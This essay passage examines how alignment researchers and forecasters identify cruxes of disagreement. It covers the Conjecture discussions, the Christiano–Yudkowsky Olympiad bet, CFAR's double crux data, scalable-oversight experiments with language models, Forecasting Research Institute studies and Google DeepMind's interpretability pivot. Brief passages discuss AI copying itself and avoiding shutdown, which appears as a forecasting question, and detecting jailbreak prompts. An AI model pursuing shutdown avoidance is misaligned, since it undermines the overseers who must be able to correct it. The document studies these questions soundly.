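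### Conjecture's discussions and employers' limits

Conjecture, a London alignment company, followed MIRI's example at the end of 2022 with a more structured format, intended to identify cruxes and publish them. It argued that publishing makes it harder for people to change position unnoticed, lets commenters catch mistakes, and allows later arguments to build on earlier ones.

Each discussion took place in writing in a private Slack channel and lasted about two hours. The pair agreed on topics beforehand, with "How hard is alignment?" as the default. Where possible, a moderator helped them find their cruxes and summarised the points in dispute. Afterwards, participants could clarify what they had written, remove anything sensitive, or veto publication. Conjecture added the veto for people at AI companies, who expected their managers and communications staff to examine whatever they said.

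On 11 December 2022 Christiano, who by then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), talked to Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. The published record, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, begins with their estimates of alignment's share of total investment in AI. Christiano expected 5–50%, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano then predicted that Alfour would not count much of the spending as "real alignment", so their true disagreement was about what counts as progress. Alfour agreed. Because they defined alignment spending differently, financial data alone could not have settled the disagreement.

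Christiano and Alfour made more progress on a question about supervision. Christiano proposed training one AI to make plans and another to help people evaluate those plans. Alfour doubted that the evaluator could keep up once the plans became complex and dangerous. Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would carry over to new situations when the evaluator's would not, given that both learn from the same data. Alfour turned out to have misunderstood the proposal. After Christiano explained it, Alfour moved to another worry, that even a well-aligned AI would become part of a larger, unaligned system of tools and other AIs.

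The record ends this part with a "Recap of Cruxes", which begins with Alfour's worry about larger systems. The recap is a good list of where the two differ and why, but it also includes points on which they agreed. Both accepted, for example, that an AI with something as simple as a notepad can think in ways that the AI alone cannot. The recap also doesn't include what either man would conclude if he turned out to be wrong, so a reader can't tell which of these points are cruxes in the strict sense.

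The same month, Shah, who worked at DeepMind, talked to Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Olivia Jimenez published a summary and transcript the following May as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (2023). Leahy expected AI to become much more capable very suddenly, in what alignment researchers call a "sharp left turn". The moderator, Akash Wasil, suggested asking Shah how his views would change if this were going to happen. Shah replied that he couldn't work that out without a more precise definition. He agreed with most of the reasons Leahy gave, but the two disagreed when Wasil asked how likely AI was to get out of control and cause extinction or something similar. Leahy answered 90%, while Shah answered that it was less likely than not.

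They then found a more specific disagreement, about how long an AI would take to go from being too disorganised to take over the world to being able to do so. Shah thought it would take at least a year, and that people could use the time before and during that year to improve their supervision. Leahy expected it to take less than a year, and asked what anyone could achieve in a year anyway. So the length of the transition may not have been a crux for Leahy, who would still have been pessimistic if Shah had been right.

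Conjecture invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, ARC and MIRI, along with some independent researchers. People from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI accepted, as did Wentworth, an independent researcher. The OpenAI researcher completed a discussion, but OpenAI strongly recommended not publishing it, and Conjecture withheld it. Conjecture reported that most of the people it contacted were very interested, but that many later said their organisations wouldn't approve. It concluded that employers were discouraging people from speaking openly about AI risk, and paused the project.

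After readers asked questions, Conjecture admitted that it had overgeneralised. People at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI had simply not been interested at the time, while those at Anthropic had described their company as very strict about public communications. Shah, whose discussion was still unpublished, objected to the impression that DeepMind was holding it up. He was waiting for Conjecture to tidy the transcript and hadn't yet sent it to anyone at DeepMind for review. He didn't expect heavy scrutiny there, and thought it mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind had discouraged him from discussing his views, as his many public comments showed.

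After these corrections, the evidence of employers' limits mainly concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. That is still a serious gap, since both companies build the systems and employ many of the people whose cruxes would be most useful to know. A veto makes it easier to accept an invitation, but it also means that the published discussions come from people whose employers don't mind. The risk of speaking openly came up again in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for breaking its policies on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers disputed that account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

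### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement that they could settle by observation. In November 2021 they gave different probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition in which secondary-school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

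Christiano also wrote that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and in a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

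Measured by expected reduction in squared error, the question had very little value of information for Christiano in advance. If a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, then the lack of one should lower it to about 28%. He thought gold only 8% likely, so he could expect the answer to remove less than 2% of his uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues would call the question a red flag. It wasn't a crux in CFAR's sense either, because even a gold medal would have left him undecided about a hard takeoff.

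Christiano knew the question was a poor test. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract a lot of money. He thought other questions would bear on this, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed about. Yudkowsky replied that he had offered several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends and somebody spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that if Yudkowsky won, he could hardly collect until just before the end of the world.

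In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced an AI that had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. A public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve as "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano had said there that, by that stage, only the 2025 Olympiad would count. According to a comment under his original post, the market resolved as "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

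Yudkowsky had therefore made the better forecast about gold. But the sixth problem is normally the hardest under the rule that Christiano had chosen, and he had written in 2022 that gold without the hardest problems would move him in the same direction, but less. Others disagreed about how much anyone should learn from the result. Mowshowitz was impressed that general-purpose language models had reached gold without tools, and expected large gains in other kinds of reasoning. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the competition had little chance of revealing new abilities, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones that AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed.

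Christiano confirmed that he had lost, but this didn't commit him to a new credence in a hard takeoff. Neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have publicly explained how the result affected his wider view, so it is unclear whether Christiano made the updates he had listed, even in reduced form. One commenter who returned to the post after the result was known wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

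## What measured tests of crux-finding show

Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecast is a single case, and nobody measured whether looking for cruxes improved the discussions at MIRI and Conjecture. A few people have collected figures on crux-finding elsewhere. Dan, Sabien's colleague at CFAR, posted some on double crux itself in the comments under Lewis's 2017 essay.

### CFAR's workshop figures

After a class on double crux, workshop participants paired off, chose something they disagreed about and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with a few staff on hand to help. They then rated from 0 to 10 how easily they had found an interesting disagreement and how valuable the conversation had been, and recorded whether they had found a double crux. Of the 124 people in Dan's figures, 49% answered "yes", and the rest chose "no", "sort of" or "almost". The average rating for the conversation's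 value was 7.82.

That is within the range at which Sabien had said he would value the technique highly. But the participants decided for themselves what counted as success, so a pair who agreed only that everything depended on which option had better consequences could have answered "yes". Their speed is also a little suspicious, because Tyre likes to set aside four hours and half of these beginners reported success in twenty minutes. They may have picked easy disagreements or applied a loose standard.

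Dan gave average ratings for several overlapping groups, from which one can calculate averages for four non-overlapping groups. A rating of 7 or more counts here as finding a disagreement easily.

| Average value of the conversation | Found a double crux | Didn't find one |
|---|---|---|
| Found a disagreement easily | 8.4 (43 people) | 7.9 (43 people) |
| Had more trouble | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

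People who found a double crux rated their conversations about half a point higher than people who didn't. People who found a disagreement easily rated theirs about a full point higher than those who didn't. Even the 20 people who had trouble finding a disagreement and never found a double crux gave their conversations 6.8 out of 10, so most of what participants valued doesn't seem to have depended on a shared crux. Finding a crux may not have caused the half-point difference, since people who enjoyed a conversation may have been more willing to say they had found one. A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone left with more accurate beliefs or made a better decision.

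Sabien described an informal comparison that comes closer to an experiment. At one workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants in the usual way, while Sabien talked with the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. When the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements, the double crux group did noticeably better. Sabien gave no numbers, and the groups had different teachers. He also pointed out that only the double crux group was taught to turn disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. If Tyre is right that most of double crux's power comes from being specific, this difference could explain much of the result even if no one found a crux.

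### Lewis's objections and his bets

Lewis found the comparison interesting and thought it a pity that it had emerged deep in a comment thread. He gave the rest of CFAR's evidence very little weight. The people judging the technique had also developed it, and good results brought CFAR money and standing. Participants had often paid a lot to attend and wouldn't want to think they had wasted it. Spending several days with interesting people and entertaining teachers could also make everything they learned there seem more useful. Lewis argued that people can be sincere and still biased, as CFAR itself teaches, and he didn't accuse anyone of lying. Practitioners of complementary medicine can also point to thousands of satisfied patients, but their treatments do no better than placebo in proper trials. He thought such reports shouldn't have persuaded even the staff who collected them.

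His experience in public health gave him another reason to suspect that goodwill produced the results, because an elaborate treatment can work for a simple reason. For example, schools of psychotherapy with incompatible theories seem to do about equally well, and perhaps no better than a sympathetic listener.

Sabien replied that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops, and that most of the strongest critics had never tried it with a skilled partner. He accepted that CFAR might be deceiving itself, or that social pressure might have affected the reports, and thought both possibilities worth investigating. He also listed his own cruxes. He would drastically reduce his support if more than half of the people who had reported valuable experiences to him later found that the benefit hadn't lasted, or if four good sceptics tried his version and told him it had added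 nothing. These conditions are unusually clear, and a follow-up survey could have tested the first. Lewis declined to try double crux with an instructor because he didn't think a good experience of his own should persuade him when hundreds of other people's had not.

He offered bets instead. He promised £100 to the first person to show that CFAR's next impact report contained an objective measure, such as participants' incomes or an independent assessor's rating of their conversations. He also offered three-to-one odds that CFAR would publish no peer-reviewed study within two years, and four-to-one odds that, if it did, the study would find no significant benefit on any objective outcome chosen in advance.

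One commenter objected that publishing in a good journal takes about 300 hours of useless bureaucratic work. He suggested that someone both sides trusted, such as Christiano or Karnofsky, judge whether CFAR's data were good enough, and Lewis agreed. The commenter was unsure about accepting the bet at four-to-one odds but thought he would probably accept five to one, since he expected any such study to favour CFAR. He mainly doubted whether CFAR would ever run a study, and without one neither of them could win the bet.

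Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of double crux on people, so the evidence that it helps two willing colleagues is mostly testimony. Testimony from workshops is even weaker evidence about whether researchers who state their cruxes publicly choose better research agendas.

### Experiments on AI models

Researchers have started to test crux-finding on language models, which are cheap to test in large numbers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted double crux to supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They gave pairs of strong models very hard multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. A weaker model then read up to five rounds of discussion and judged which answer was correct. In the debate version, each strong model defended its first answer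 throughout. In the collaborative version, each looked for the crux of the disagreement in every round and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's.

The judge was right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative discussions and 49.2% after the debates. It was right 57.0% of the time when it read separate arguments from the two models, and 19.6% when it had no help. The collaborative discussions beat the debates in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and question sets.

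This is a large difference, but it may have little to do with cruxes. Unlike the debaters, the collaborators could change their answers, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test models that could do so without looking for a crux. The collaborators ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, so the result depended mostly on which model switched to the other's answer. The better model in each pair, working alone, was right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judge.

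Discussion lowered judges' accuracy on one set of questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 63.6% of the questions on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. Judges were right on about 57% when they read the two models' separate arguments, but on only about 38% after the models had looked for cruxes together. The models had often come to agree on the wrong answer. Lewis had warned that settling a shared crux could mislead people in much the same way.

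*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can name its cruxes in advance. The paper defines a crux as a question on which a model's separate attempts at the same forecast disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, a model read scouting reports on both teams and predicted which questions its forecasts would disagree about. It then made nine forecasts of the game from those reports, and the researchers compared every pair to find where they disagreed.

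The researchers pooled the predicted and discovered cruxes for each game and grouped those that meant the same thing. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes of both kinds. When the researchers shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" at random, the figure was 39.2%. The lower figure means that the two lists were mostly about different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. For one game, the model expected its forecasts to differ over whether free throws would be decisive, but they differed over how many times one team had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game. In 15 forecasting questions about world events, the overlap was 39.9%, against 70.9% after shuffling, though there the model predicted its cruxes without seeing the search results that its forecasts would use.

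Free throws might greatly affect a game even if every forecast treats them alike, so some of the predicted cruxes may have identified what matters to the game rather than where the forecasts differ. Reber and colleagues also gave every crux equal weight, and acknowledge that most of the cruxes the model missed may have been trivial. They mention another new test, CruxBench, which scores a model's proposed crux by how far a prediction market moves when the answer is known. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking the moment at random, so finding questions that matter seems hard even by this more direct measure.

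Neither experiment can show anything about people, but researchers could also ask people to list their cruxes before a discussion and then check which points they turn out to disagree about.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The most careful measurements of crux-finding between people come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

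The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a more specific task. This project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the test or questions meant to settle the matter. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the project. According to the institute's summary, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism community.

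For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They had to look for cruxes in the value-of-information sense, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would be expected to shift their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as much as possible.

| Median for each group | Sceptics | Concerned |
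|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

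The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard, so the discussion may have done little to narrow the gap. At the end, the typical concerned participant still thought a catastrophe was well over 100 times as likely as the typical sceptic did.

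Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the result, since everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Still, one reader of the summary noticed that the sceptics left out an important point when they described the concerned position. The concerned group had begun its own defence with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics may have understood each argument without appreciating that their opponents thought disaster was likely unless people prevented it.

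### What the participants' cruxes could settle

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments, but a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if AI kept improving for years and nobody found such abilities.

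Yet the participants' own forecasts implied that learning it would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair, or roughly 5%. Ruth and Daniel's invented crux would close about half of their gap. The results for individuals were slightly better. At least half of each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. These were the best questions the participants found in two months of searching with researchers' help.

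The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this may be unavoidable. It argues that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. The institute's own example of Alice and Bob and explosive growth shows that this argument doesn't always hold. It is more convincing for people who have discussed a subject for years, as alignment researchers often have, because they have probably dealt with the easy questions already.

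The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one group's question would often have had little effect on the other group's views. This matters for research funding, because a result that greatly changes how supporters see an agenda's prospects may mean little to the sceptics deciding whether to fund it. Some often-discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, turned out to be weak cruxes for both groups.

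A highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, because if ten well-informed colleagues become more worried, they have probably learned something, even if you don't yet know what. But it gives two people little to investigate, and if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can keep a mistaken view for a long time. Shlegeris's choice between MIRI and Christiano depended on a similar judgment about whom to trust. Researchers who publish only technical cruxes may be leaving out one of the things most likely to change their minds.

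The participants learned a good deal about why they disagreed. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, and their estimates of very bad outcomes over a thousand years were fairly close, but the sceptics expected any disaster to take much longer. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

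This was progress by Sabien's standard, because people who had seemed to disagree about everything could now say where they differed. But most of these differences concern events that nobody can observe by 2030. A funder could use them to understand why two advisers disagree, though not to decide which one to believe.

As of late 2026, the deadline for the METR question is at least three years away, so a negative answer isn't possible yet. A positive answer could come sooner, but an alarming incident or a high score on some other test wouldn't be enough, because the question depends on what evaluators find. People may also disagree about what counts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report found several of its definitions confusing, and thought that one criterion was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

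The 5% figure also depends on what the participants in 2023 thought they would conclude from each answer. To find out whether they were right, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to ask the same 22 people again. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's newer panel, which follows experts' forecasts of AI over time. The panel could record how expert opinion changes, but it can't replace asking the original participants again.

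The project had no comparison group that argued for eight weeks without looking for cruxes, so it can't show whether crux-finding was better or worse than ordinary discussion. Its participants also disagreed about the size of a risk, and a dispute over research agendas may be easier. Ruth and Daniel agree that hidden objectives would be dangerous, and need only decide how to look for them. Two researchers who both worry about the risk might find better cruxes with each other than either could with a sceptic. The institute's methods would suit a study of such pairs.

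### Better questions

The institute has also tested whether asking experts for cruxes produces better questions than people would otherwise ask. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events would significantly change that estimate, counting only events the person thought at least 10% likely. The researchers wrote 75 precise forecasting questions from the answers.

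Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were by estimating the chance of each event and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

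This is the clearest evidence that deliberately looking for cruxes helps, but the comparison favored the interview questions. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and hardly anyone writes those questions to be informative about extinction. The 13 interview questions had also been filtered. A harder test would compare the interview questions with questions from experts who had the same amount of time but no instructions about cruxes.

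Even the best questions were only modestly informative. The top one was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly. On average, the superforecasters expected its answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. For the best platform question, about whether a project to align superhuman AI would succeed, the figure was 0.28%.

The scores also depend on who is judging. These superforecasters were fairly sceptical about AI risk and found questions about concrete harms most informative. In a smaller set of answers from concerned experts, questions about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI scored better. Someone choosing between alignment agendas would probably care more about the experts' questions, but a score from either group measures only how much its members expect to learn.

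The method is also expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. A funder could use the basic idea cheaply by asking applicants which observable events would change their minds and asking reviewers how much each event would change theirs. That would be better than asking for a theory of change, but the answers would still be predictions about what people will think later.

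### Short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs

If cruxes about the distant future can't be tested, funders might instead trust the people whose short-term forecasts come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* partially tests this idea with data from the 2022 tournament. It compares participants' forecasts on 38 short-term questions, whose answers are now known, with their estimates of long-term risk.

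Nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, including the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%, so the experts were about as doubtful as Christiano. Forecasters had overestimated how fast some climate technology would advance. Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

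The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate, so following the better forecasters would have done almost nothing to settle the argument about AI risk.

This result is also limited because many of the questions were about subjects like bioweapons and renewable energy, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. Neither group forecast better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue, so 38 questions may not separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. More questions will have answers in 2030.

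The finding also counts only against using short-term questions to decide whom to defer to. Christiano could still learn something about a hard takeoff from the gold medal, even if predicting the medal correctly doesn't make Yudkowsky more reliable about extinction. A resolved crux can therefore still be useful evidence about an agenda.

### What happens when scientists test their disagreements

Scientists have used adversarial collaboration for decades on questions they can settle by experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the views of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said that people in these projects rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider".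 Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough.

Most participants thought their project was more work than usual but also better than their other research. Agreeing on a method forced them to justify choices they normally made without thinking. One team discovered that a decision in its own analysis had partly caused the contradiction it was trying to explain. Participants recommended choosing opponents carefully, involving a neutral arbiter and writing down everyone's predictions beforehand. Researchers who disagree about an alignment experiment could follow this advice without settling whose agenda is better.

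These are participants' own accounts, and they have many of the problems Lewis saw in CFAR's. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, so people who hope the method will work produced much of this research. That makes the institute's disappointing results about AI risk easier to trust.

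AI has helped at least one recent adversarial collaboration succeed. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about why people overestimate how many faces in a picture belong to a minority group. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the group is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models organised the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers improved the designs and ran two experiments, in which the error did grow. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged.

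Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with adversarial collaboration without AI, so nobody knows how much the models contributed. The dispute was also unusually suitable, because both camps could say exactly what they expected to see and the experiments measured what they disagreed about. A dispute over whether one interpretability method finds more planted objectives than another could meet those conditions, but one over whether interpretability will make much more powerful AI safe could not, at least for now.

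When theories are further apart, a fair test can miss what matters most. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) comes from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, who looked for experiments where every theory yielded a prediction. Some theories yielded one only with extra assumptions, which left little confidence in it. The search for common ground could also lead to experiments on side issues instead of the theories' main claims. Ruth and Daniel's test with planted objectives has this weakness, because Ruth's case for interpretability depends on finding objectives that nobody planted.

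## Whether stated cruxes guide what researchers do

When Ruth writes that two failed experiments would move her to behavioural testing, she is predicting her own behaviour. A funder can use the prediction only if her choice depends on the belief she named and she would change her work after giving it up. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people know their own reasons. There is less evidence on whether researchers change their work when they change their minds about a crux, but a few alignment teams have explained their changes of direction in enough detail to examine.

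### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described a study in which 52 people at a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered. The paper also describes students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside. They often said that the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but it hadn't.

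Nisbett and Wilson thought people usually explain a choice as an observer would, by picking a plausible cause. They described some of their experiments to outsiders, who guessed much the same reasons the participants gave. If alignment researchers do this too, Ruth's stated crux may just be what her colleagues would expect an interpretability researcher to say.

Critics answered that the stocking study was a harsh test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the effect of position shows up only when you compare many people, and each shopper saw the stockings once. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever they saw no difference. If so, they were right to say they were judging quality. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts more reliably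 during a task than when they explain them afterwards. This suggests asking researchers for their cruxes while they are still choosing an agenda.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) developed a way to identify individual false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made with about as much confidence and detail as they gave for their real ones. One participant praised the woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

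This "choice blindness" extends to opinions. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral issues and secretly reversed two of the statements after they had answered. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. But when Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, they had an expert interviewer guide people through describing some of their choices, and with that help people detected 80% of the swaps. This is encouraging for double crux with a good facilitator, as Tyre usually teaches it, but less so for someone who fills in a form alone, without such help.

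Giving reasons can also make a judgment worse. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. In a second experiment, 243 students chose psychology courses, and those who analysed their reasons were less likely to sign up for the courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit.

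Whether giving reasons harms judgment seems to depend on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon.

### From jam to research agendas

Choosing a research agenda is at least partly a factual judgment, which makes it more like estimating the Amazon than tasting jam. Shlegeris's list of beliefs about AGI is a chain of factual claims, and writing it out exposed gaps that he had missed for years. Researchers also spend months on the decision, keep notes, and have colleagues who ask awkward questions. And they can find several good reasons for choosing between interpretability and behavioural testing, whereas a shopper choosing between identical stockings has none to find.

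Researchers also choose agendas for less analytical reasons. They talk about "taste" in problems, which they may be no better at explaining than students are at explaining why they prefer one jam to another. An agenda can also appeal because a friend works on it, a mentor admires it or it suits the researcher's skills, and these influences are easy to leave off a list of technical beliefs. Shlegeris did not mention his two-to-one count of people he trusted until students questioned him.

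The experiments also don't test the most important part of a crux, which is the researcher's prediction of how they would respond to future evidence. Participants only explained choices they had already made. Ruth could misunderstand why she entered interpretability and still be right that two failures would make her leave. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers predict such responses accurately. The experiments do justify doubting a confident, fluent explanation that nobody has checked against behaviour.

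Even an accurate crux is useful only if the researcher who stated it acts on it. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. Many of the experiments concerned habits such as exercise, so the figures don't transfer directly to research. But grants, half-written papers and years of specialised skill also make it hard for researchers to change direction.

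### What Google DeepMind's team said beforehand

The best-documented change of agenda concerns sparse autoencoders, the main tool of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2024. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Models seem to represent more concepts than a list has numbers, so a single number rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original list from them. Researchers hoped each latent would stand for one concept people could understand, such as unsafe computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge.

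In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals for sparse autoencoders were to scale them up to larger models and to do more basic science on them. That July, in the public talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2024), said he felt optimistic but that important questions remained. He wanted people to find out whether sparse autoencoders helped with real tasks, such as dealing with false answers, before the field relied on them too heavily. A questioner asked whether he had tried to falsify interpretability's core hypothesis, that models learn algorithms people can understand. Nanda said he had no good ideas for doing so, because failing to find such an algorithm might only mean the researchers weren't skilled enough.

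By October, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, called interpretability one of the company's three "big bets" in technical safety. They measured progress on sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately these networks rebuilt activations from a given number of latents. In December, Nanda gave a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on what the year's evidence showed about sparse autoencoders.

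The team had said publicly that usefulness was an open question, which is close to naming a crux, but it doesn't seem to have said what result would make it scale back the work. Someone reading its reports in 2024 might reasonably have thought the crux was accurate reconstruction, since the team kept improving that.

The team later criticised itself for this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that better reconstruction scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. In another talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. Later evidence supports the complaint about reconstruction scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data where the true features were known. Three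 of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features.

### The probing experiment

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from Nanda's team, published a different kind of test. They reasoned that sparse autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to one of Google's Gemma 2 models, including prompts with a "jailbreak", a trick to bypass a model's safeguards.

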